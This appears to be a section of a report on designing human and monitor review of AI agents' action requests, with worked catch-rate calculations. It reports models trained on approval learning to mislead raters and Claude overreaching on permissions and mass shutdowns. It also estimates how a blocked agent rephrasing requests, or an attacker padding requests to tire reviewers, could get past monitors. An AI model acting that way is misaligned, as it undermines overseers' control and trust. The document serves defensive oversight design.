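| The second always copies | 70% |

Adding a second reviewer to a weak review still leaves it weak. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, and two people as inattentive as they were would together catch about 25%.

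The rule for disagreements matters as much as the second person. If one approval is enough to let a request run, two reviewers who each catch 70% of harmful requests will stop only 49%, fewer than one reviewer would alone. If one refusal is enough to stop a request, the pair will stop 91%, but false alarms will nearly double, from 1% to 2%. The English screening centres ask a third reader or a group to settle disagreements. A third reviewer who also catches 70% would bring the total to about 78%: the 49% that the first two both refuse, plus 70% of the 42% on which they disagree. This process would stop almost no harmless requests. The total would be higher if the third reviewer looked harder, as they presumably would, knowing that two colleagues had disagreed.

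Second reviews also use up time that could go to requests nobody has read. A first reading has a 70% chance of catching any harm in a request, and a second adds at most 21 percentage points. So reviewers should read every request the risk tiers escalate before they read any of them twice. In the earlier example, the tiers sent 300 requests a day to a team that could handle 360. The team could use the 60 spare reviews, which take 240 minutes, to read the riskiest requests a second time. If those included four of the seven harmful ones, independent second readings would stop another 0.84 a day on average, on top of the 4.9 that the first readings stop.

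### When the second reviewer knows the first answer

In practice, second reviewers often know what the first reviewer found. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses they observed. Only 36, or 1%, were checked independently. For more than nine out of ten, the first nurse passed on information that could influence the second. Among doses that required a double check, the error rate was not significantly lower when nurses completed the check than when they skipped it or left it incomplete. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they chose the doses they had doubts about. The 36 independent checks are too few to show how well nurses would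 do if they checked separately.

The breast screening trial is more reassuring. In 16 of the 46 centres, software hid the first reader's decision from the second, while in the rest the second reader could look it up. Cancer detection was 0.88% in both groups, based on the counts Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published. However, nobody assigned the centres at random, and readers who could look may not have done so. These readers also face regular audits of their own results, which gives them much more reason to form their own opinion than a colleague who adds a second approval to someone else's.

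An approval screen should hide the first reviewer's answer and comments from the second reviewer by default, since this adds no work. The software can send requests to the second reviewer in no particular order and release the answers when both are in. To measure how often reviewers copy, an organisation can plant harmful requests and show the second reviewer a false approval from a colleague on a random half of them. If reviewers catch 70% without the false approval and 35% with it, they are copying about half the time. If they catch 70% either way but the pair together catches well under 91%, the rate expected if their misses were independent, the two people probably share a blind spot.

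European law will soon require a second reviewer in one narrow case. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks a face out of a crowd, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law makes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for this class of system, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Most of the rule's value comes from keeping the two checks separate, because a second person who sees the first confirmation could simply defer to it.

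### A tired, a habituated or an outmatched reviewer

A tired reviewer needs a slower queue, a shorter day or some other work each hour. A rested second reviewer can also help, but two people at the end of the same ten-hour shift are likely to miss the same requests.

The habit of clicking through prompts without reading them is harder to break by moving reviewers around. In the experiment with repeated dialogues, the habit formed within minutes, so a reviewer who returns from a break could soon be clicking through again. Transferring a reviewer to another agent won't help much either if that agent uses the same prompt. Showing fewer prompts, or making reviewers type what they are about to delete, addresses the habit directly. Transfers make more sense for a reviewer who reads each request but has come to trust one agent too much.

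When a reviewer cannot understand the plan, adding a specialist might help, but rest or a colleague with the same training will not. In the earlier example, both reviewers miss the same one in five harmful requests because they cannot recognise them. If a specialist who catches 60% of every kind of harmful request, including those, replaces the second reviewer, the pair catches 0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%, compared with 79% before. The specialist catches fewer requests overall than the reviewer they replace, but adds more to the pair because they and the first reviewer miss different requests.

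| Measure | Reviewer it suits | Cost in reviewing time for a team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes of other work each hour | Tired | None, if that work already exists |
| Ten minutes' rest after every 20 | Tired, with a very fast queue | Up to 600 minutes a day |
| Transfer to another agent | Too trusting of one agent | 900 minutes per move, if the newcomer works at half speed for a week |
| Second reviewer for 60 requests | Tired or habituated, if the second is neither | 240 minutes a day |
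| Specialist for 20 plans at 20 minutes each | Outmatched | 400 minutes a day of the specialist's time |

The specialist's time is the hardest to find, and for some plans no single person will know enough. The organisation may have no reviewer who can judge the whole of a plan that combines genetics, statistics and database work, although each reviewer could judge part of it.

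## Require plans in steps that can be checked separately

When no single reviewer can judge a whole plan, an organisation can ask the agent to submit it in parts that people or programs can judge one at a time. Reading the whole plan more carefully may not be enough, because in experiments attentive people have approved a lot of wrong work that was too hard for them to check.

### Careful people approve wrong answers

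Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they like more frequent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training also makes mistakes harder to spot. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that a small model had written before and after RLHF. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Another 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text.

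| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Answers about a text, after training on ratings for that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a text, after training on general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The training barely improved the model's answers. The share of wrong programs the students caught fell from about 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

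These models were small and are now several generations old. For the programs, Wen and colleagues also replaced human ratings with a reward for passing two simple tests. A model they rewarded for being correct misled people far less, so the problem seems to come from rewarding approval.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on mathematical and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to give explanations that made their wrong answers harder to recognise, though most of the raters were AI models. In a smaller test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

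The raters benefited from outside information, such as a fact check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not from explanations rewritten in a different style. An approval screen therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's own account of its work.

### What makes a step checkable

A checkable step is a part of a plan that does one thing and comes with four pieces of information:

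- what must be true before it starts
- what it does
- what evidence will show that it worked
- how to undo it, or a plain statement that nobody can.

The evidence has to be something that would look different if the step had failed. If an agent missed some customers when copying a database, it might still report that it had finished, but the customer counts in the two databases would differ.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies two quantities that limit how far anyone can rely on such a check. One is how often the check passes a false claim even when the person does it properly. The other is how often the person does it wrongly. The chance that a faulty step gets through is at most their sum:

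chance of a miss ≤ chance that the check fails to show the fault + chance that the person does the check wrongly

If counting customers misses 5% of faulty copies, and a tired reviewer misreads the counts 10% of the time, at most 15% of faulty copies get through. A better check reduces the 5%, and a program that compares the counts could bring the 10% close to zero.

### Moving a customer database

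Suppose an online shop's agent asks to move the customer database to a new server on Saturday night. If it submits the plan as one request, the reviewer gets a script of several hundred lines with a summary. The reviewer runs customer service and can't tell whether the script is safe. The agent could instead submit the same plan as ten separate steps.

| Step | True before it starts | Evidence that it worked | How to undo it | Who checks |
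|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every program that uses the old database | The agent can read the connection logs | The list matches a year of logs, and each team confirms its own programs | Nothing to undo | Person |
| 2. Back up the old database | There is enough storage | A test copy restored from the backup has the same number of customers and orders | Delete the backup | Program |
| 3. Create an empty database on the new server | The server is in an approved country | The tables match the old ones, and only named accounts can log in | Delete it | Program |
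| 4. Write the copying script | Step 3 has passed | The script reads only the old database, writes only to the new one and sends nothing elsewhere | Discard the script | Monitor |
| 5. Copy 1,000 customers as a trial | Steps 2 and 4 have passed | Twenty customers have the same address, orders and marketing consent in both databases | Empty the new database | Person |
| 6. Copy everything and keep the copy up to date | The trial has passed | Counts and checksums match | Empty the new database | Program |
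| 7. Place test orders | The copy is complete | Every order arrives with the right price and address | Delete the test orders | Program |
| 8. Switch the shop to the new database | Steps 1 to 7 have passed, and staff have rehearsed switching back | Real orders arrive, and errors stay at their usual level | Switch back and copy the new orders across | Person |
| 9. Keep the old database unchanged for 14 days | The switch has passed | No program still tries to use it | Reopen it for changes | Program |
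| 10. Delete the old database | A fresh backup works, and every team from step 1 agrees | The shop runs normally without it | Impossible once the backup expires | Person |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from data and that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes.

The reviewer from customer service can't read the script, but knows what a customer's record should look like and so can check step 5 well. Other people can check the steps that need their knowledge. The finance team knows about the report it runs each January, and the shop's manager knows when few people are buying.

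The order of the steps also protects a reviewer who misjudges one of them. If the script loses some customer records, the counts in step 6 show it before any shopper is affected. The only irreversible step comes last, after two weeks of evidence from the running shop.

This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about research that is hard for people to supervise, and warns that some parts may remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. In the database plan, someone has to decide whether 14 days is long enough, since a program that runs once a quarter would probably not show up in that time.

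The database is also a convenient example because much of the evidence consists of counts and comparisons, which a program can check. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for agents, most evidence for supervising intermediate steps comes from mathematics and programming, and open-ended agent work often has no verifiable answer for each step. For example, a program could check very little of an agent's plan for negotiating with a supplier.

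### An agent that dropped half a transaction

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a similar design on 248 people recruited online. Each person supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. It wrote a plan in steps, then turned each step into one action.

| What people could do | Tasks with a correct result |
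|---|---|
| Accept the plan and the actions as they were | 54% |
| Correct each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Edit the plan and correct each action | 56% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Three of the six original plans had flaws, and people who could not edit them trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones, roughly 87% of the time. Their trust was sometimes reasonable, because the agent usually completed one of the flawed plans correctly anyway. But one plan for exchanging currency could not succeed, and at least 80% of these participants still trusted it.

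That plan put two transactions into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions every time. Participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting steps, and a tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but only about one in nine got the correct result. A program could have enforced the rule by rejecting any step that contained two actions.

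Editing also made good plans worse. The three good plans started with the top quality score of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. Some of the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject may also have been better left unchanged.

Correcting the agent's actions did help with a travel plan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5% of participants got a correct result when they couldn't correct the actions, and about 23% did when they could. Reviewers of the database move would likewise miss problems if they approved all ten steps on Friday and never looked at the evidence that came in over the weekend.

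### Subtasks help until the AI is wrong

Other experiments split up questions instead of plans. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had more than 420 people answer questions from a set of 1,886. People alone got 50% right by majority vote, and the model GPT-5-mini got 69%. The researchers then took 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model divided each question into subtasks and answered them. A person then answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers.

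Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on factual research. It did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model split up the subject matter of a conversation but left out the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each of these sets contributed only about ten questions, so the result is rough, but it suggests that checking parts separately may miss harm that people can see only in the whole.

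In a larger study that followed in October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including robot plans that might be unsafe. The majority judgement of three people decided each item.

| Correct judgements | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that the AI got right | about 78% | about 89% |
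| Items that the AI got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe robot plans | 89.7% | 84.9% |

People became slightly more accurate overall, but corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The share of unsafe plans they missed rose from 10.3% to 15.1%. The software had usually filled in the AI's answers to the subtasks before people saw them. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of these answers, so people mostly read the AI's work instead of doing any themselves.

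The study did not assign people to the two conditions at random, and only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so subtasks may not have caused the whole difference. Still, earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked facts in AI answers. They relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

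In step 5 of the database move, the screen should therefore show each customer's old and new records side by side, without a message that they match. A more interactive layout may also help a little. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checking solutions to school mathematics problems tended to do better with interactive displays of the reasoning than with plain text, though the differences for individual kinds of error were not statistically significant.

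Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. But in later tests on a wider range of tasks, Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone this way. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations, which did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the human and the AI. The AI was often confident when it was wrong, so its confidence was a poor guide to which steps a person needed to rate.

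### Let a second AI argue against the step

For steps that remain matters of judgement, an organisation can give the reviewer both sides of the argument. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

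| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, arguing for a right or wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate did help, but from a low starting point, because the researchers arranged for about half the people to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. With two statements to choose from, 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary approval prompt, where one agent argues for its own plan, is more like the single adviser, which did not help people.

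Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. An organisation that wants a monitor to judge such debates should test that monitor first, even if debates help its human reviewers.

For step 10, one AI could argue for deleting the old database after 14 days and another for keeping it longer. The second might point out that a quarterly report has not yet run, and the reviewer can confirm this with a phone call.

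### Train models to write work that others can check

Developers can also try to make the model's work easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a training game for two models.

1. A model called the prover writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second model, the verifier, estimates how likely the solution is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.
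3. In its helpful role, the prover earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
4. In its "sneaky" role, it earns most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
5. The verifier learns to tell them apart.

The work counts as checkable if the prover's correct solutions convince the verifier and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can make the verifier accept a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues say the resulting style of reasoning is also checkable by humans.

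However, models trained this way solve fewer problems correctly than models trained only to be right, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and using a separate "translator" model to rewrite its solution in a form that others can check, with the same answer.

An organisation could arrange its agents similarly, with one devising the plan and another writing it out as checkable steps. The second agent could leave something out, so the software should run only the steps that reviewers saw.

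### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the extreme case, because a program can check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's cleverness or persuasiveness makes no difference.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

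A smaller release in August shows how much checking a formal proof can save. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model produced a 249-page manuscript with solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. The accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a gap in a proof, so readers don't have to check the logic on all 249 pages themselves.

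Reviewers still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one stated in the manuscript, and that the file doesn't assume anything extra. If a definition excluded the hard cases, the proof would be valid, but only for a much easier theorem. People also have to help with the formal version. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, and takes responsibility for their correctness.

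If the 722 manuscripts are as long on average as those ten results, they total about 18,000 pages. Readers need experts in each field to check any that lack a formal proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier attempt at ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

Spot checks are a poor substitute for checking every step. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded 1,860 steps in 200 mathematical solutions by AI models and found 58% of the steps correct. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. Mistakes tended to appear in the middle of a solution, so a reader who checked only the opening could easily have approved a wrong one.

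A few steps in the database plan can be checked almost as rigorously as a formal proof. A program can verify that two databases hold the same records without relying on the agent's claims, but no program can determine whether the company should move its customers' data to that server, just as Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

### Twenty steps take an hour or twelve minutes

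Splitting a plan into steps creates more requests to review. The ten steps would probably become 20, because each large table in the database needs its own copy and its own check. At three minutes a step, a person would need an hour to check them all. If software checks 16 and people check only the four that need human review, the people's share takes 12 minutes.

Suppose agents submit 20 such plans a day. Reading each plan whole for 20 minutes takes 400 minutes. Checking every step by hand takes 1,200 minutes, two thirds of the time a team of five has. If software checks all but four steps per plan, checking the rest by hand takes 240 minutes. The saving therefore depends on how many steps software can check, and a plan with few such steps is faster to read whole.

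Somebody also has to write the software checks. If writing all 16 takes eight hours and they save 48 minutes on each plan, it takes ten plans to save as much time as was spent writing them. A shop that moves its database once would spend more time writing the checks than it saved, although checks for common steps such as backups would be useful in other plans too.

The plan also has to stop for human review four times instead of once. A request takes an average of 20 minutes to get through a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, so the four stops add up to 80 minutes.

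### Most sound plans could fail a check

False alarms add up as well. If each check wrongly stops 5% of sound steps, and the false alarms are independent, the chance that a sound plan of 20 steps meets at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

On a day with 20 sound plans, false alarms would stop about 13, enough that reviewers would learn to override failed checks out of habit. Stopping no more than 10% of sound plans would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% or less for each check.

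Software checks can often keep false alarms to 0.5%, but human checks probably can't. If a plan goes through 16 software checks at that rate and four human checks at 5%, about 25% of sound plans will be stopped somewhere, mostly by the human checks.

Repeating a failed check helps only if it failed by chance. If the counts differ because customers kept signing up during the copying, they will differ again. It may work better to have someone else examine the objection. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a proof-checking system that divides the work this way. One AI agent splits up the proof and lists everything that might be wrong. Another takes each suspected error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The reasoning is that errors are easier to confirm than to find, and that a model that can't find a mistake can often correct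 it once someone points it out.

If such a second look dismissed 80% of the false alarms, their rate per step would fall from 5% to 1%, and 18% of sound plans would stop instead of 64%. The second look might also dismiss some real faults, so planted faults should go through both stages.

More steps don't improve the catch rate in the same way. If one step of a plan is harmful and its check catches 70% of such faults, the plan has a 70% chance of being stopped for the right reason. This is true whether the plan has five steps or fifty, because the other checks cover different steps.

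### Harm that no single step contains

Every step of a plan can pass its check while the steps together do harm. In step 2, the agent restores the backup on a spare machine to show that the backup works. Suppose that in step 7 it lets an outside testing firm log in to the spare machines and place test orders. The restored copy has the right number of customers and the test orders arrive correctly, so both steps pass, but the firm can now read every customer's record. Running totals and records of what an agent has read help against harm spread over low-tier actions, but they might not reveal this problem, because the agent never sent the data anywhere.

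One remedy is to state conditions that must hold from the beginning of the plan to the end, and have a program test them after every step. For the database move they might be:

- only six named accounts can read customer records on any machine
- at least one complete copy exists that the agent cannot delete
- no customer record leaves the approved country.

A test of the accounts would have revealed the testing firm's access if it had included the spare machines. These conditions still catch only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

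A person therefore has to judge the whole plan too. A single page can show its goal, the steps that nobody can undo, and everything the plan leaves behind, including spare copies, new accounts and changed permissions. It helps to ask what anyone will be able to do afterwards that they couldn't do before. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the script to see that the plan would give an outside firm access to two million customer records.

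Suppose a reviewer who reads the whole script catches 30% of harmful plans. Among the harmful plans, 80% have one faulty step, and the other 20% do harm only in combination. With invented catch rates, splitting gives these results:

| Review | Catch rate for harmful plans |
|---|---|
| Whole script only | 30% |
| Steps only, with 70% of faulty steps caught | 56% |
| Steps, then the whole, with 30% of harmful combinations caught | 62% |
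| The same, but half of all harmful plans do harm only in combination | 50% |

The last two rows may be optimistic. A reviewer who has just seen 20 passed checks may assume the whole plan is safe, so it is better to judge the page before any results appear and again before the irreversible step.

If judging the whole plan takes ten minutes, each plan takes 22 minutes of people's time, slightly more than the 20 minutes needed to read the script. Splitting plans like this one therefore doesn't save time, but it is worth doing if reviewers catch a larger share of harmful plans. An organisation can test this by planting harmful plans, some split and some whole, and comparing how often similar reviewers catch each kind.

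### The agent decides where to cut

The agent that writes the plan usually also chooses the steps and the evidence. It could offer matching counts as proof that step 6 worked and leave out the checksums. The counts would match even if the script had changed every customer's marketing consent to "yes". The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programs became better at passing people's tests because training had rewarded them for passing simple ones. An agent rewarded for approved plans could similarly learn to choose easy evidence.

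For common kinds of plan, the organisation can write the required steps and checks itself. Every database migration would need a test restore of the backup, checksums and a rehearsal of the rollback, whatever the agent proposes. For an unusual plan, a person or another model who has seen only the goal can list the evidence they would want, then compare that list with the agent's. Anything missing from the agent's list is a reason to ask for another step.

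The software should also give the agent only the access that each step describes. During step 6, the agent needs only to read the old database and write to the new one, so a deletion hidden in the copying script would fail. These limits keep a step from doing much more than described, though it could still do less.

Finally, someone other than the agent can test the checks by deliberately adding faults to a copy of the new database. They might remove 100 customers, swap two addresses, change 50 marketing consents and let an unlisted account log in. If the checks pass the damaged copy, they would probably have passed a damaged migration too. Like planted cases, the faults should change from one test to the next and stay hidden, in this case from the agent.

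## Combine the designs: a worked example

Take the organisation whose agents submit 2,000 requests a day and whose five reviewers can read 450 of them carefully. Comparing the designs, alone and together, requires some more figures, all of which are assumptions:

- Ten of the 2,000 requests are harmful.
- A careful reviewer catches 70% of the harmful requests they read. A reviewer who hurries through everything catches 15%. Either one wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests.
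- The top risk tier contains 450 requests, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones.
- The monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones.
- A request goes ahead unless a reviewer or the monitor stops it.

Some of these figures have rough support. The 15% is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, and the monitor's 90% is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI report for their own monitors. For careful review, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that people caught about two thirds of the threats in 40,000 plays of an online game. But the game's author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous. For example, a command that reads a user's shell settings exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there.

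The estimate of ten harmful requests a day is probably too high. Anthropic's monitor blocks about one decision in 47,000, which in this example would be one request every 23 days.

### Six designs on the same day

| Design | Calculation | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry through all 2,000 | 10 × 0.15 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Read a random 450 carefully | 10 × 0.225 × 0.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
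| Read the top tier of 450 | 8 × 0.7 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Read what the monitor flags, and audit others at random | 9 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.18 × 0.7 | 6.4 | 4 |
| The same, with two independent reviewers on flagged requests | 9 × 0.91 + 1 × 0.12 × 0.7 | 8.3 | 4 |
| Let the monitor block whatever it flags | 10 × 0.9 | 9.0 | 100 |

The first two designs are almost tied, and a small change in the assumptions would reverse them. Hurrying through everything stops more harm as soon as hurried reviewers catch more than 15.75%. They may well do so. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, assumes that each minute of review removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the first minute achieves the most. The share caught after *t* minutes is then

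1 − e^(−κt)

where κ measures how fast the reviewer finds problems. If four minutes catch 70%, κ is about 0.30, and the 54 seconds available for each of 2,000 requests would catch 24%. Hurrying would then stop 2.4 harmful requests a day, compared with 1.6 from careful reading of a random 450.

Choosing requests by risk tier makes the largest difference in the table, raising catches from 1.6 to 5.6 with the same people working the same hours. The monitor adds less than one more catch, but it leaves most of the team's time free. It flags only about 108 requests, so the team can have two people read each one and still have 233 reviews left for audits.

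That free time also protects the design when reviewers are absent. If the team can do only 360 careful reviews, the top-tier design drops from 5.6 to about 4.5, while the monitor with one reviewer stays at 6.4.

### When to let the monitor block outright

Blocking stops the most harm but also stops about 100 harmless requests a day. Leaving audits aside, it stops 2.7 more harmful requests than one reviewer and about 98 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice if a harmful action is more than about 36 times as bad as a needless refusal. Compared with two reviewers, it stops only 0.8 more harmful requests, and the threshold rises to about 120 times. Turan weights a catastrophic miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. At that ratio, blocking would be better than one reviewer but worse than two.

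These break-even points depend on the base rate of harmful requests. With one a day instead of ten, each design would stop the same share of harmful requests, but the monitor would still flag about 100 harmless ones, so both break-even points would be ten times higher.

A more precise monitor changes the comparison more than anything the reviewers do. A monitor that matched the two-stage classifier Anthropic described in March, which missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, would stop 8.3 harmful requests and only 8 harmless ones.

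The organisation can also let the monitor block only requests for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose 5 of the 9 harmful requests it flags, and 20 of the 100 harmless ones, involve such actions. If the monitor blocks those 25 and two reviewers read the others, the process stops about 8.7 harmful requests and 24 harmless ones, compared with 9 and 100 if the monitor blocked everything it flagged.

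A blocked agent may try the same thing again in other words, whereas the example so far assumes that it gives up or finds a safer way. According to OpenAI, Codex's Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. If the monitor caught each attempt 90% of the time, independently, an agent would have a 27% chance of getting through in three tries. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed in harmless requests could try ten times, with a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The real figures should be lower, because a monitor that has recognised a danger once will probably recognise it again. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, false alarms alone would almost never produce ten denials in 50 reviews, so someone should look at any session that reaches that number.

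### How one design changes another

In the table, reviewers use their spare time to audit unflagged requests at random. They would catch more harmful requests by reading the 421 unflagged requests in the top tier. If the monitor misses a tenth of harmful requests both inside and outside the tier, those 421 requests contain 0.8 harmful ones on average, and reviewers have time to read 81% of the 421. The design then stops 6.8 harmful requests a day instead of 6.4. Some audits should stay random, to cover the lower tiers.

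Tiers and monitors also tend to miss different things. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to obtain a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch by comparing the role with the user's request. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which software runs on a cluster of machines. A rule that escalates every mass shutdown would have caught that without checking what the user wanted.

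A precise monitor also makes it harder for an attacker to exhaust the reviewers. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. The simulated reviewer starts to tire after 25 requests, so with a monitor that escalates 5%, the attacker would need about 500. The numbers depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, but an attacker would have to add more harmless actions whenever the system escalates a smaller share of them.

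Under the formula from *Queue & AI*, one person reading for eight minutes catches 91%, the same as two independent people reading for four minutes each. But the formula leaves out blind spots, so a second reviewer is more useful than extra time mainly when the two people know different things.

**Holds and audits.** Audited requests have to wait for the auditor, so the software can choose the sample as requests arrive and hold only those. A wider hold on permanent actions also means that an auditor who finds one harmful request may find similar ones still waiting. The hold has to last longer than the whole response. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes on its internal Codex traffic and training runs. In its September incident, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run after a person began reviewing the alert. On those figures, the minimum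 hold would be about three hours.

**Checkable steps and capacity.** *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If checkable steps halve that time, reviewers can do 900 careful reviews instead of 450. An organisation that relies on tiers could then have two people read the whole top tier, which would raise its catches from 5.6 to 7.3. One that uses the monitor with a single reviewer would gain only about 0.2 catches from more random audits, because it already had time to spare. Checkable steps may rarely halve review time, though, since the database plan in the last section took slightly longer to review in steps.

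**Growth.** A monitor can also increase the work it is meant to reduce. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although busier developers may be more likely to choose it. Reading every flagged request twice uses 217 of the 450 reviews. If requests doubled every year, the spare capacity would last just over a year. If harder plans also made each review take 20% longer every year, the load would grow 2 × 1.2 = 2.4-fold a year, and the spare capacity would run out in ten months.

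### A weaker monitor and outmatched reviewers

Now suppose the monitor misses half the harmful requests, perhaps because the organisation has moved to a new agent. Or suppose reviewers catch only 30%, because the plans are too hard for them to understand. The table shows each case and both together. For hurried reading, the 15% falls in the same proportion as the 70%.

| Harmful requests stopped per day | Original assumptions | Monitor misses half | Reviewers catch 30% | Both |
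|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry through everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Read a random 450 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Read the top tier | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Read flagged requests, then audit at random | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Read flagged requests, then the rest of the top tier | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Two reviewers on flagged requests, then random audits | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
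| Monitor blocks alone | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Monitor blocks, people read the rest of the top tier | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 6.2 |

With the weaker monitor, reading the top tier stops more harm than reading flagged requests and auditing at random, or even letting the monitor block requests alone. An organisation that dropped its tiers when it bought the monitor would now be worse off than before it bought it. If reviewers instead spend their spare time on the rest of the top tier, the loss is much smaller, from 6.8 to 5.8.

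When the reviewers are outmatched, every design that depends on their approval works less well. A second reviewer helps less if both people lack the same knowledge. The figure of 4.6 assumes that they miss different requests, and it drops to about 2.7 if they don't. Blocking is unaffected because nobody can release what the monitor stops, but the 100 harmless requests therefore stay blocked too.

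The last design does best in every column because the monitor's blocks don't depend on good reviewers and the tiers don't depend on a good monitor. Its figures are probably too high, though. Anthropic's testers were only about a third as likely to catch a command the classifier had missed as one it had blocked. If the same were true here, the 7.8 would fall to about 6.0.

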